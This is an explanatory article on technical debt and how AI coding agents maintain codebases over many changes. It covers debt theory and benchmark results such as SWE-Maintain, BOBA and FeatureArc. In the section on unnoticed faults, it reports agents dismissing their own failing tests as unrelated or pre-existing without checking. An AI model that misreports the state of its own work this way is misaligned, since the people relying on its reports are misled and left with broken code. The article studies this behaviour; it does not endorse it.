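# Technical debt and long-term codebase maintenance by AI coding agents

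## Coding agents, repositories and tests

AI coding agents are language models that read files, edit code and run commands in a loop until they judge a task finished. They complete most programming tasks that people give them one at a time. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they can also maintain a program, where each change builds on their earlier ones. With models from early 2026, scores above 80% on isolated tasks fell to at most 38% when the agents did the same tasks in sequence on their own code. One suspected cause is technical debt, the extra work that a change adds to later changes. Assessing this explanation requires some knowledge of how programmers store and check code, how agents work, and how researchers score the code they produce.

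### Repositories and their tests

Programmers keep a project in a repository. GitHub, a widely used site for hosting code, compares a repository to a project folder that also stores every file's revision history. That history consists of commits, which are recorded changes to one or more files. Each commit has a unique identifier, an author, a date and usually a short message about what changed. Anyone can look back through the commits to find out when a line appeared and who wrote it, but the reason for the line is on record only if its author wrote it down.

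Programmers on a shared project rarely edit the main version directly. They work on a branch, which is a parallel version of the repository, and then open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the branch into the main version. Collaborators comment on the changed lines, the author revises them, automatic checks run, and somebody merges the result, as GitHub's *About pull requests* describes. Many pull requests address an issue, which is a written bug report or feature request.

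The automatic checks are mostly tests. A test is a short piece of code that runs part of the program and compares the result with the expected one. A test for a calendar program might compute the day after 28 February 2028 and fail unless the result is 29 February. A project's tests make up its test suite. Under continuous integration, programmers commit often to the shared repository and a server runs the suite on the new commits. According to GitHub's *Continuous integration*, the results then appear in the pull request, so reviewers can see whether the change introduces an error.

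A project's test suite is its main protection against regressions, which are changes that break behaviour that worked before. The suite catches a regression only if somebody wrote a test for the affected behaviour. Ordinary tests also check only what the code does, so a tangled program gets the same result as a tidy one with the same behaviour.

### What a coding agent does

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies its tools, manages its context and controls when it runs. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a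 tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle can repeat for hundreds of tool calls, and it ends when the model writes a message to the user without requesting another tool. The agent's main output is usually the code it has written or changed on the user's machine, and the final message may be only one line long.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes what the company's coding agent might do when a user asks it to fix failing tests. It might run the test suite, read the error output, find and read the relevant source files, edit them, and run the tests again. Rerunning the tests is good practice, but the basic loop does not enforce it. The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools, which can happen while tests still fail or before any test has run. Deng and colleagues found that one of the models they studied, GPT-5.2-Codex,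 rarely ran tests at all.

An agent's memory is also limited by its model's context window, which is the amount of text the model can take in and produce in one call. Each tool output lengthens the prompt, so a long job eventually fills the window. The harness then compacts the conversation, replacing the full record with a shorter one. Anthropic warns that compaction may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation, though it keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code.

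Agents lose more context between sessions. The edited files stay on disk, but the conversation usually does not carry over. A new Claude Code session, for example, starts with a fresh context window unless the user resumes an old one. Users can write a file of standing instructions for the project, and Claude Code also saves its own notes about corrections and preferences. Both load at the start of each session, but Anthropic describes them as context rather than enforced rules, so the model may not follow them. An agent can also read the commit history.

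Suppose an agent adds a special case because a supplier's data feed is temporarily broken. If it leaves no comment, note or commit message explaining this, an agent working on the same file in a later session cannot tell whether the special case is temporary or permanent. A human colleague might remember the reason or know whom to ask.

Researchers differ on how much of this memory to allow. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) starts every stage in a fresh container (a sealed-off computing environment) and carries over only the working directory, without the earlier conversation. An early decision can then affect a later one only through the files, which is convenient for studying the code itself. Deng and colleagues let the agent continue through a whole sequence of tasks while its harness compacts the conversation, which is closer to leaving an agent at work for a day.

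### How a benchmark scores a task

Most methods of scoring coding agents derive from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023). Jimenez, Yang and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories and kept those that had been merged, resolved an issue, and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after applying each human fix, and kept only the 2,294 tasks in which at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it.

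The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. The issues average 195 words and the codebases 438,000 lines, while the human solutions change about 33 lines on average, so much of the difficulty lies in finding the right place. The agent returns a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change. The scorer applies the patch and runs two groups of tests:

- **Fail-to-pass tests** fail on the original code and pass once the human fix is in. They check whether the patch does what the issue asked.
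- **Pass-to-pass tests** pass both before and after the human fix. They check whether the patch has broken anything else. In SWE-bench the median task has 51 tests of earlier behaviour.

A task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes, and the resolve rate is the share of tasks resolved. The scoring tests are hidden, as *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) notes, so an agent cannot simply keep editing the code until they pass.

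Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied this strict rule to 20 long tasks in *LongCLI-Bench*. Agents preserved over 98% of existing behaviour on average, by a step-by-step score, but they preserved all of it in only 70% to 88% of runs, depending on the model. Some benchmarks therefore also measure partial success. In *SWE-EVO*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) report a "fix rate", the fraction of fail-to-pass tests that pass after the patch, which drops to zero if any pass-to-pass test fails. They add that the fix rate is not a complete measure of code quality or maintainability.

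An invented example shows what such a score leaves out. A program exports reports as CSV files, a simple text format for tables, and an issue asks for a second format, JSON. Two functions are involved, one that writes the contents and one that names the file. Both already receive the name of the format as `fmt`, though CSV is the only one so far. One agent submits this patch:

```python
def export(report, fmt):
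    if fmt == "json":
        return to_json(report)
    return to_csv(report)

def file_name(report, fmt):
    if fmt == "json":
        return report.title + ".json"
    return report.title + ".csv"
```

Another agent submits this one:

```python
FORMATS = {"csv": to_csv, "json": to_json}

def export(report, fmt):
    return FORMATS[fmt](report)

def file_name(report, fmt):
    return report.title + "." + fmt
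```

The fail-to-pass tests export a report as JSON and check its contents and file name. The pass-to-pass tests do the same for CSV. Both patches pass all of these tests, so both agents get full marks.

Now someone opens an issue requesting XML. With the extensible patch, the next agent writes the XML converter and adds one entry to the list of formats. With the brittle patch, it has to find both functions and add a branch to each. If it changes only `export`, the program writes XML into a `.csv` file without an error message. The risk of missing a function is small when there are only two, but considerable when the same check appears in fifteen places. However, the extensible patch will have gained very little if nobody ever asks for a third format.

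Orlanski and colleagues built a benchmark to test how an agent's early design choices affect later work. In one problem, an agent writes a code-search tool that at first handles only Python files. The second stage adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that wrote Python-specific logic throughout the first version has to rewrite it at both stages. Putting the language-specific parts behind a common interface avoids those rewrites.

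### Isolated and continuous evaluation

SWE-bench cannot measure how a brittle patch affects later tasks, because it evaluates each task in isolation. In isolated evaluation, the scorer discards the agent's code after each task, and the next task starts from a fresh copy taken from the project's history. In continuous evaluation, the next task starts from the code the agent left behind.

| | Isolated evaluation | Continuous evaluation |
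|---|---|---|
| Starting code | A fresh copy from the project's history | Whatever the previous task left |
| Who wrote it | The project's human developers | The agent, either from nothing or on top of a human-written base |
| What a failure can mean | The agent could not do this task | The agent could not do this task, or an earlier change had already broken something the task needs, or the earlier code was too hard to extend |

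Continuous scores are harder to interpret because mistakes can carry over from one task to the next. A test may fail at the tenth task because of a mistake in the second, and the total score alone does not show where the problem began. Isolated scores avoid this ambiguity, so they remain better for finding out whether a model can do a particular job.

Deng and colleagues ran a continuous and an isolated version of the same 98 milestones, each a coherent group of changes from the history of one of seven open-source projects. In the continuous version, a planner releases a milestone once the agent has submitted the milestones it depends on. After each submission, the scorer copies the code into a separate container and tests it there while the agent keeps working in the original. In the isolated version, every milestone starts from the real project's correct code.

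The pairing matters because a task can be hard simply by being large. Le and colleagues' tasks each cover a whole release of a program, with changes to 21 files on average. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model of late 2025, resolved only 22.9% of them, compared with 72.8% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had checked for clear descriptions and reliable tests. Every release-sized task began from human-written code, so the drop cannot come from the agent's own earlier work and is not evidence of poor maintenance. Running the same milestones both ways rules out size as an explanation, but an agent deep in a sequence also has a long and repeatedly compacted conversation, which could affect its results.

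None of this points to a general weakness at programming. In October 2023, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of SWE-bench. When Feng and colleagues looked for hard tasks in early 2026, they tried 958 university computer science assignments on Codex and discarded most of them, many because the agent already did them well. As of December 2026, an agent can often complete alone a job that would take an experienced programmer a full working day or longer. Anthropic reports that the number of changes it merges per day has grown more than tenfold, so much that its code storage system became its biggest development bottleneck, though the count doesn't separate agents' work from people's. The models behind the 38% figure date from early 2026, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

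## What technical debt is

*The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992), a short report on a program for managing short-term investments, introduced the idea of technical debt by comparing shipping the first version of code to borrowing money. Cunningham wrote that such code may work fine and satisfy the customer, but too much of it makes a program impossible to master. A little debt speeds up development if the team soon repays it with a rewrite. Until then, "every minute spent on not-quite-right code counts as interest on that debt."

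Many programmers later took Cunningham's debt metaphor as permission to write poor code and tidy it up afterwards. He rejected that reading in a 2009 video, *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*. His team had written the best code it could with a partial understanding of the problem. The debt was the gap between the program and what the team had learned since, and the team repaid it by refactoring, which means changing the structure of code without changing what it does.

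Researchers now use the term more broadly. At a 2016 seminar, Avgeriou, Kruchten and colleagues agreed to define technical debt as any design or code that is expedient in the short term but can make future changes more costly or impossible (*Managing Technical Debt in Software Engineering*, 2016). They limited the term to the software's internal qualities, mainly how easily programmers can maintain and extend it.

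### Principal and interest

The principal of a technical debt is the work needed to fix the code. The interest is the extra work each later change takes until someone fixes it. Cunningham wrote only of interest in 1992, and later writers added the principal.

Suppose a programmer can add a feature with a two-hour shortcut or a ten-hour design, and the shortcut makes every later change to that code take one hour longer. After *n* later changes, the shortcut has taken up 2 + *n* hours, against 10 for the design. The totals are equal at eight changes, and from the ninth onward the shortcut takes up more time. If the code is changed only three times, the shortcut takes up five hours in total, five fewer than the design. Kruchten, Nord and Ozkaya (2012), in *Technical Debt*, suggest that flexibility nobody uses can also be a debt if it gets in the way of other work.

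Once the shortcut is in place, a replacement that takes ten hours and saves one hour per change is worthwhile only if more than ten changes remain, however much extra time the team has already spent. In *Technical Debt*, Fowler (2019) gives a similar example in days. A feature that would take four days in clear code takes six in a confusing module, and cleaning up the module takes five. Cleaning up first takes longer for one such feature (nine days against six) but saves time over three (17 against 18). Fowler warns that programmers estimate these numbers badly, and recommends cleaning up gradually in the parts of the code that change most.

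Kruchten said on the podcast Conversations about Software Engineering that the principal becomes harder to repay as new code comes to depend on the old. The interest can also rise. If the first later change takes one extra hour, the second two, the third three, and so on, the two-hour shortcut becomes the worse choice at the fourth change instead of the ninth.

### Older theories of decay

Computer scientists were studying the decline of programs well before Cunningham's metaphor. Meir Lehman examined IBM's programming process in 1969 and published three "laws of software evolution" in 1974, based on the company's OS/360 operating system. By 1996 there were eight, and *Metrics and Laws of Software Evolution* (Lehman, Ramil and colleagues, 1997) lists them all. They apply only to software that deals with the real world, which has to change as the world does. The first law is that such a program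 becomes less and less satisfactory unless programmers continually adapt it. The second is that its complexity increases as it evolves unless they work to maintain or reduce it. Two others are that a program needs ever more functions to keep its users satisfied, and that users will see its quality decline without rigorous maintenance. The rest describe regularities in growth, work rate and feedback.

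The law of continuing change has held up much better than the law of increasing complexity. *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) reviewed nine main studies of open-source projects. All nine supported continuing change and continuing growth, while eight contradicted increasing complexity at least in part. Most of these studies measured size over time. If each change made the next one harder, growth should slow down, yet several projects grew at an increasing rate, including the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). This evidence is indirect, because a popular project can attract enough new programmers to grow faster even while each change takes longer. The law also makes an exception for programs that receive maintenance work, and successful projects may have done that work. Decay is therefore better understood as a tendency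 that maintenance can offset than as inevitable.

Lehman described trends in whole systems, and Parnas explained how the damage happens in his 1994 lecture *Software Aging*. Some programs age because nobody changes them. Parnas had written one in 1960 that would still do its job perfectly on the right computer, but users had come to expect more. Other programs age because of how they are changed, which Parnas called "ignorant surgery". A program's designer usually has a simple concept in mind, and maintainers who don't know it make changes that violate it. The next maintainer then has to know both the original rules and the exceptions. After many such changes, neither the designers nor the maintainers understand the program. Documentation also falls behind, because updating it doesn't speed up the next release.

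A coding agent starting a new session is like this uninformed maintainer, though it can read far more of the code before changing it than a person in a hurry would.

### What does not count as debt

Kruchten and colleagues point out that users can see bugs, whereas only developers can see debt. The brittle CSV patch described earlier exported every report correctly, so it contained debt but no bug. The patch could later produce a mislabelled XML file, which would be a bug.

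Research on agents needs this distinction because broken behaviour also makes later work harder. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate two problems that an agent can leave behind: code debt, which lies in how working code is written, and inherited test failures, which are tests of earlier tasks that already fail when the next task begins. They treat both as technical debt, although the 2016 definition would cover only code debt. Better design or refactoring reduces code debt, while an agent that leaves tests failing needs to find and fix the faults before it moves on.

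Some complexity comes from the problem itself and is not technical debt, because no better design would remove it. For example, a year in the modern calendar is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except for century years that are not divisible by 400. Any program that identifies leap years correctly has to express this rule.

Poor style is debt only if it slows somebody down. A misleading function name slows the next reader, who has to open the function to find out what it does, but mixing single and double quotation marks rarely slows anyone. *Reframing Technical Debt* (Avgeriou, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2025) therefore excludes rule violations that a checking tool reports but that cause no extra work later.

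People can also lose their understanding of code that has not changed. If the only programmer who knows a payment system leaves, the next change to it will take longer. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) summarises a proposal by the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey to give such losses their own names. Cognitive debt is the loss of a team's shared understanding, and intent debt is the lack of a written record of the team's reasons, which refactoring cannot recover.

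### Hard cases

Ugly code that nobody touches again has a principal but no interest. Fowler notes that the metaphor is inexact here, because a bank charges interest as time passes, while bad code creates extra work only when somebody has to deal with it. He would leave such code alone. The 2016 definition covers this case by including "contingent" liabilities, which become real only if the code has to change.

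By the same reasoning, shortcuts make sense in throwaway code. If nobody changes the code later, the two-hour version saves eight hours and creates no extra work. The risk is that people keep using the code. Cunningham's own product grew from a working prototype, and his team had to rewrite parts of it many times.

Clean code that does the wrong thing may be a bug or a debt. If a tidy function adds sales tax twice, that is a bug. But if a shop asks for a program that stores one address per customer, and later finds that customers want deliveries to several, the program has a debt. It is well written and does what the shop requested, yet every new delivery feature has to work around the single address. This is debt in Cunningham's original sense, because the program no longer matches what its owners understand. Clean code makes the program easier to correct, which is why he insisted on it.

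The amount of technical debt in code depends on who makes the next change. If the same check has to be updated in fifteen places, a person will find the work tedious and may well miss one, while an agent might find all fifteen with a single search. The interest on that debt is then small for the agent and larger for the person, and a project that uses both has to count the interest for each.

Some messy code is hard for agents, however. In *Agentic Debt*, Kakkar describes asking Claude for a simple feature in a codebase with three nearly identical copies of the same interface code. Claude changed the wrong copy. After Kakkar merged the three, deleting about 2,000 lines, Claude added the feature on the first attempt. This is one anecdote, but it fits Kakkar's view that code people can follow is also easier for agents to change.

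### Three ways to measure debt

The easiest measures to compute are static metrics, which a tool calculates from the source code without running it. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, usually the number of decision points plus one. Cognitive complexity adds one for each break in the straight-line flow, and another for each level of nesting around that break. A function with three `if` statements in a row has a cyclomatic complexity of 4 and a cognitive complexity of 3. If the three are nested inside each other, cyclomatic complexity is still 4 but cognitive complexity rises to 6.

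The Maintainability Index combines several counts into one score, with higher values meaning code that is easier to maintain. A common version is:

MI = 171 − 5.2 ln *V* − 0.23 *G* − 16.2 ln *L*

Here *G* is cyclomatic complexity and *L* is the number of lines. *V* is Halstead volume, the total number of operators and operands multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct ones. The index depends heavily on length, since doubling *L* alone lowers it by about 11 points, as much as adding 49 decision points.

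Static metrics don't measure whether a branch is necessary or whether anybody will ever change the code. Each function in the brittle CSV patch has a cyclomatic complexity of 2, compared with 1 in the extensible patch, but a function with one unavoidable `if` also scores 2. The metrics also miss most design mistakes. The industry examples at the 2016 seminar all suggested that the most significant debt comes from design trade-offs that code-quality measures cannot detect.

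Code complexity and size metrics have also done poorly at predicting where agents will fail. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared how agents performed on the same follow-up task when given human-written and agent-written versions of the same functions. In 405 cases where the agent succeeded on only one version, differences in cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity, Halstead volume and number of statements did not predict which version it would fail on.

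Success on later tasks is a more direct measure. Researchers take the share of later tasks that an agent completes on the code in question and subtract the share it completes on a reference version. The result depends on the choice of tasks, since a task that never touches the bad code cannot reveal it. The measure also counts inherited failures as code debt unless researchers check for them separately, and it misses debt that makes a task take more work but doesn't stop the agent from completing it.

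*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) found that messy code made a coding agent do more work. The researchers built six pairs of repositories with the same behaviour but different cleanliness by having agents either degrade clean code or tidy messy code. They wrote 33 tasks, 27 of which took the agent through the parts of the code where the versions differed most, and ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 ten times on each version. The agent passed the hidden tests about equally often on both, but on the cleaner code it used 7 to 8% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. Both researchers work for SonarSource, which sells the tool they used to define cleanliness.

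Effort on later tasks is the closest of these measures to Cunningham's interest. For people, effort is measured in working time, and Gullstrand Heander and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which developers wasted an average of 23% of it on technical debt. For agents, researchers count tokens, requests to the model or steps. These counts are hard to compare when a run fails, because failed runs stop at different points. Pan and colleagues therefore compared effort only on the 325 of 1,996 tasks that agents completed both from their own earlier code and from the developers' code. The agents used about 3% more tokens on their own code, a difference that could be due to chance. This method leaves out every task that failed because of the debt, and the debt's effect may be largest on those tasks.

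Effort also rises with the amount of code. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues had agents review and fix 465 agent-written pull requests, and compared the number of tokens used with CodeHealth, a ten-point quality score from the company CodeScene, where Borg works. Agents used 3.5 to 6.1% fewer tokens for each extra point, but the association disappeared after adjusting for file size. The researchers think unhealthy code takes more tokens because its files are longer, but they cannot rule out that length alone explains the difference.

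None of these methods measures the principal. To learn that, somebody has to repair the code and record how long it takes.

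## Failures passed on from earlier changes

Pan and colleagues built a benchmark, SWE-Maintain, to test whether code debt or inherited test failures make an agent's later tasks harder. Its 100 episodes come from 50 open-source Python projects, and each is a series of three changes that the project's developers made, mostly bug fixes, new features and changes in behaviour. In October 2026 they reported results for five coding systems, including Claude Code and the open-source platform OpenHands, each running on two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731.

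### The same task from two starting points

An agent may fail the third stage of an episode because of its own earlier code or simply because the stage is hard. To separate these causes, Pan and colleagues ran every second and third stage twice, once starting from the developers' code for the earlier stages, as SWE-bench would, and once from the code the same agent had left after doing those stages itself. The instruction, model, limits and hidden tests were the same in both runs, so any consistent difference must come from the starting code. Every run began in a new session, without the agent's earlier conversation.

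The earlier tests must also remain valid at later stages, because developers sometimes change old behaviour on purpose. Pan and colleagues replayed the developers' patches in order and kept an episode only if all earlier tests still passed after each patch, except a few that a later patch had deliberately made obsolete. If an earlier test fails in an agent's episode, the agent's code is therefore at fault.

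Both sets of runs start the first stage from identical code, so any difference between them at that stage is due to chance. The runs that would later continue on the agent's own code did 1.8 percentage points better there (95% confidence interval 0.0 to 3.7), so chance doesn't explain why they did worse afterwards.

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) had already run chains of bug fixes starting from both the developers' code and the code left by the agents' own earlier fixes. Averaged over seven models and three ways of managing context, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when starting from the developers' code and 36.5% when starting from their own. The fixes in each chain overlapped in the same files, functions or classes, so an early mistake was likely to affect a later fix. Pan and colleagues went further and sorted the later tasks by whether the agent's starting code still passed the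 earlier tests.

### What the agents inherited

Pan and colleagues scored each later task on new-task success, which requires the current stage's tests to pass, and on the stricter "event resolve rate", which also requires the tests of all earlier stages to pass. Over 1,996 paired tasks, new-task success was 5.6 points lower on the agents' own code (interval 4.1 to 7.2), and it was lower for all ten combinations of system and model. The event resolve rate fell from 33.6% to 19.6%. The best combination completed all three stages with everything working in only 24% of episodes.

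The loss came almost entirely from starting code that was already faulty:

| Agent's starting code | Later tasks | Strict success from developers' code | Strict success from agent's code | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All later tasks | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 (−16.1 to −11.9) |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 (−24.5 to −19.3) |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 (−0.9 to +5.5) |
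| Passes all earlier tests, and new task not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 (−0.5 to +6.1) |

In 68% of the later tasks, the agent started from code that already failed at least one earlier test. Only 1.9% of those tasks ended with every test passing, partly because an agent that does the new task perfectly still fails this strict measure if it leaves an old fault in place. New-task success, which doesn't penalize agents for leaving old faults, was also 7.6 points lower on the faulty code (interval 5.6 to 9.7), so the old faults made the new tasks harder too.

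Where the starting code passed all earlier tests, the agents did about as well on their own code as on the developers'. An earlier change sometimes solves a later task in advance, which would inflate the results on the agents' code, so Pan and colleagues removed 10 such tasks and another 18 that they could not check. The agents then did 2.7 points better on their own code. The interval for this difference includes zero but excludes an average disadvantage of more than about half a point for the agents' code.

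The researchers also tested six properties of an agent's earlier change, including its size, its complexity and the number of other parts of the program that depend on it, to see whether they predicted trouble with the next task. None predicted which tasks the agent would fail when starting from its own code but complete when starting from the developers' code. There were only 36 such failures, so the analysis could easily have missed a modest effect. The clearest pattern was that when the earlier change had touched functions the next task also needed to modify, the agent was more likely to succeed from its own code on a task it had failed from the developers' code, and it used fewer tokens.

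### A wrong example and a missing definition

The python_unidiff library reads diffs, which are texts listing the lines that changed between two versions of a file. At the first stage of one episode, Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash had to add a function that reads a diff from a string instead of a file. The developer had used `StringIO`, a standard Python tool that makes a string behave like an open file. The agent used `splitlines()`, which also produces a series of lines but removes the newline character from the end of each:

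```python
text = "first\nsecond\n"

list(StringIO(text))   # ["first\n", "second\n"]
text.splitlines()      # ["first", "second"]
```

The agent's version failed the hidden tests. The next task was to let the library's main class accept strings too. When the agent started from the developers' code, it used `StringIO` and passed. But when it started from its own code, it found the `splitlines()` call, used the same method and failed for the same reason. The agent could do the second task, but it followed the example of its own faulty code.

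The other case involves code that worked when the agent left it. parse_crontab interprets the timetables of cron, a program that runs jobs at set times. The first task was to make it work under Python 3, which lacks Python 2's `xrange` function. The developer defined `xrange` once for the whole file, as another name for its Python 3 replacement. The agent changed only the places that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for the first two stages.

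In later commits, the project's developers added code that used `xrange`. At the third stage, the agent had to make the program accept Sunday as the end of a range of weekdays. It succeeded when it started from the developers' version, but when it started from its own version, `xrange` was undefined and 8 of the 10 tests failed with an error in code unrelated to the task.

All the earlier tests passed, so this case is code debt rather than an inherited failure. But the debt caused problems only because other people wrote code that relied on a definition the agent had never added. SWE-Maintain's general procedure leaves out the commits between the selected stages, so it is unclear how those people's commits reached the agent's copy. The case is better evidence about projects where people and agents both commit code than about agents building only on their own work.

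Jin and colleagues found a similar problem in MONAI, a library for medical imaging. The developers' fix for one bug changed five files, while the agent changed only the two that the issue named. When the agent later edited the right file correctly for another bug, a test still failed because the changes to the other three files were missing. They also found agents changing too much. In Amaranth, a tool for designing digital hardware, an agent fixed one bug but also rewrote three unrelated files. A later issue concerned two of those files, and all eight tests for that issue failed.

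### Unfinished work and regressions

An inherited failure can be unfinished work from an earlier task or a regression, in which the agent broke work it had already completed.

Most of the inherited failures in SWE-Maintain came from work the agents had not finished. In the runs that continued on their own code, the agents solved only 43% of first stages, and the best combination solved 53%. An agent that fails the first stage starts the second from faulty code, and the third as well unless it happens to repair the fault. The roughly 570 episodes with an unsolved first stage therefore account for about 1,100 of the 1,349 faulty starts, or four-fifths. The rest come from unsolved second stages and from first-stage behaviour that the agents broke.

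In 28% of the faulty starts, the agent had produced no valid change at the preceding stage, so the unfinished work was missing code rather than faulty code. In another 26%, the failures involved missing names or mismatched function signatures, so the agent may have written working code under a name that the tests did not expect. SWE-Maintain's instructions are short (a median of 24 words), and 137 of the 300 restate a brief commit title. However, human reviewers confirmed that each instruction required the behaviour its tests checked. The loss in strict success was also at least as large on the other tasks (15.5 points) as on those with restated titles (12.3 points), so vague instructions are unlikely to explain the main result.

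Regressions are easiest to count in the runs that start from the developers' code, because that code passes every earlier test. In those runs, the agents solved the new task 45.6% of the time and solved it without breaking an earlier stage 33.6% of the time, so about a quarter of their successful changes broke something from an earlier stage.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 280 chains of 20 requests from 140 Python projects. The specifications were much longer, with a median of 493 words, and the agents completed about 95% of requests given one at a time. This suggests that stronger models and fuller instructions make unfinished work much rarer, though the projects also differ.

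The ten models produced 4,787 new failures while working through the chains. In 71% of these, the agent did not meet the new request but broke nothing else. In 24%, the new request worked but earlier behaviour broke, and in the other 5% both problems occurred. Regressions were more common among the chains' first failures, occurring in 44% of them compared with 29% of all new failures. Most of those early regressions broke something the agent itself had built earlier in the chain.

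In one chain, GPT-5.6 had to change some decorators (reusable wrappers around Python functions) that an earlier session of the same agent had written to meet a previous request. It searched the commit history for older behaviour it needed to preserve, found that the decorators had only just been added, and concluded that nothing could depend on them yet. It redesigned them, and two tests from the previous request then failed.

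Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found even fewer regressions in *FeatureArc*, where they gave ten agents 73 features to build in stages, in four programming languages. Of the runs that passed the tests for new behaviour at every stage, only 7.3% had broken some of that behaviour by the end. However, defects from earlier stages contributed to 72.9% of the failures at later stages. Deng and colleagues found that regressions did more damage on their larger milestones, where agents kept adding features but also kept breaking existing ones.

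Rerunning old tests after each change can catch regressions, but it can miss failures that began when the agent misunderstood a task, because any tests the agent wrote for that task may contain the same misunderstanding.

### Faults that agents do not notice

An agent in SWE-Maintain has little chance of repairing an old fault because nobody tells it that its previous change failed, the tests are hidden, and it no longer has the conversation from the earlier task. Pan and colleagues recommend that agents run the tests of earlier tasks before they finish, but agents can do this only if those tests are available.

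Agents can miss earlier errors even when they keep the whole conversation. In FeatureArc, the agent works through all the stages in one session, so it has received every earlier specification. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Agents repaired the error in 34 of the 50 stages where they did notice one. Three models produced these figures by labelling the agents' logs, and a human reviewer agreed with their labels on 56 of 60 sampled stages.

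Cuadron and Gupta found that agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests almost as often as submissions overall (8.3% compared with 8.6%). Agents also explained away failures that they saw. In FeatureArc, 367 stages ended with the agent's own tests failing, and in 321 of them the agent described the failure as unrelated to its change or older than it. The agent ran the same test on the starting code to check this in only 23 cases.

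Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages in which the agent had tested every requirement and passed its own tests but failed the hidden tests. In principle, the agent could have caught the mistake in all of them by reading the specifications and existing code more carefully. In 34 stages, a specification it had received stated the expected behaviour outright. The behaviour followed from the specifications in another 12 and from the existing code in the remaining 14.

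This sample came from a benchmark whose builders had already removed tasks with unfair tests. In BOBA, a model reran the failures whose cause was in doubt. It attributed 795 of the 4,787 to tests that required more than the specification or contradicted it, so the agent could not reasonably have avoided those failures.

An unnoticed fault makes the next request harder for newer models too. Cuadron and Gupta took requests that came straight after a failed one and ran them again from the developers' code:

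| Model | Failed from the developers' code | Failed after the agent's unnoticed fault | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% | 8.7 (−2.2 to 20.4) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% | 15.0 (5.7 to 24.8) |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% | 19.4 (12.4 to 27.2) |

The raw gap in FeatureArc is much larger. Agents met the new requirements in 70.2% of stages that followed a pass and 22.6% of those that followed a failure. However, an agent that has just failed is more likely to be weak or to be working on a hard feature. When agents are compared on the same stage, the rates are still 72.6% and 29.0%, but this controls only for stage difficulty, not agent strength. The paired results in the table are therefore a better guide to the effect of the fault itself, although they cover only three models.

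Even a small amount of outside information helped. Leaving the developers' tests for earlier requests in the repository raised the success rate on the next request by 4 to 5 percentage points for the two models with clean data. In another experiment, the agent received a message after each failed request saying only that verification had failed, and had one chance to repair its work. On average, the share of chains that ended with everything working rose from 51% to 59%. After a successful repair, the next request failed no more often than it did on code that had passed all along. However, allowing repairs also raised the share of chains with a regression by 3 to 9 percentage points.

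### Small projects and selected code

SWE-Maintain provides strong evidence that agents pass on faults, but weaker evidence that their working code contains no debt. Its median project has 1,744 lines of Python, which an agent can read in full within one session, and the median developer patch changes 17 lines in one file. The third stage builds on only two such changes, so a poor design has little chance to develop. Three stages may also understate the harm from inherited faults, since the gap in new-task success grew from 4.0 points at the second stage to 7.2 at the third.

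The comparison on working code also covers only tasks that followed the agents' own successes, and these tasks were easier. Starting from the developers' code, agents achieved strict success on 54.3% of them, compared with 23.7% of the tasks in the faulty group. Each pair is still a fair comparison because both runs attempt the same task. But agents may write worse code when they struggle, and in SWE-Maintain that code mostly falls into the faulty group, where any effect of bad design is mixed with the effect of the faults.

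Cuadron and Gupta reduced this problem by letting agents retry each request until their code passed the hidden tests. They then gave the agents the next request on both that code and the developers' code. Across eleven models, success was on average 1 point lower on the agents' code. Claude Opus 5 had the largest loss, at 3.6 points, and only three models had a loss that chance would not easily explain. The code had been through up to 14 earlier requests, and the gap did not grow steadily with the number of requests.

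Even with retries, each model failed to produce passing code for the comparison in 40 to 64 of the 140 projects, so some selection bias remains. The projects are also smaller than those in SWE-Maintain, with a median of 420 lines of Python before the first chain begins. *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, which tested older models, reports larger losses, of 1 to 13 points, when agents built on agent-written code.

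The changes in FeatureArc are closer in size to substantial development work, with a median of 426 changed source lines per stage in the developers' version. But Wang and colleagues did not run the later stages starting from the developers' code, so they could not measure whether working agent code is harder to extend than the developers' code when the changes are that large.

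## Complexity gathering in a few large functions

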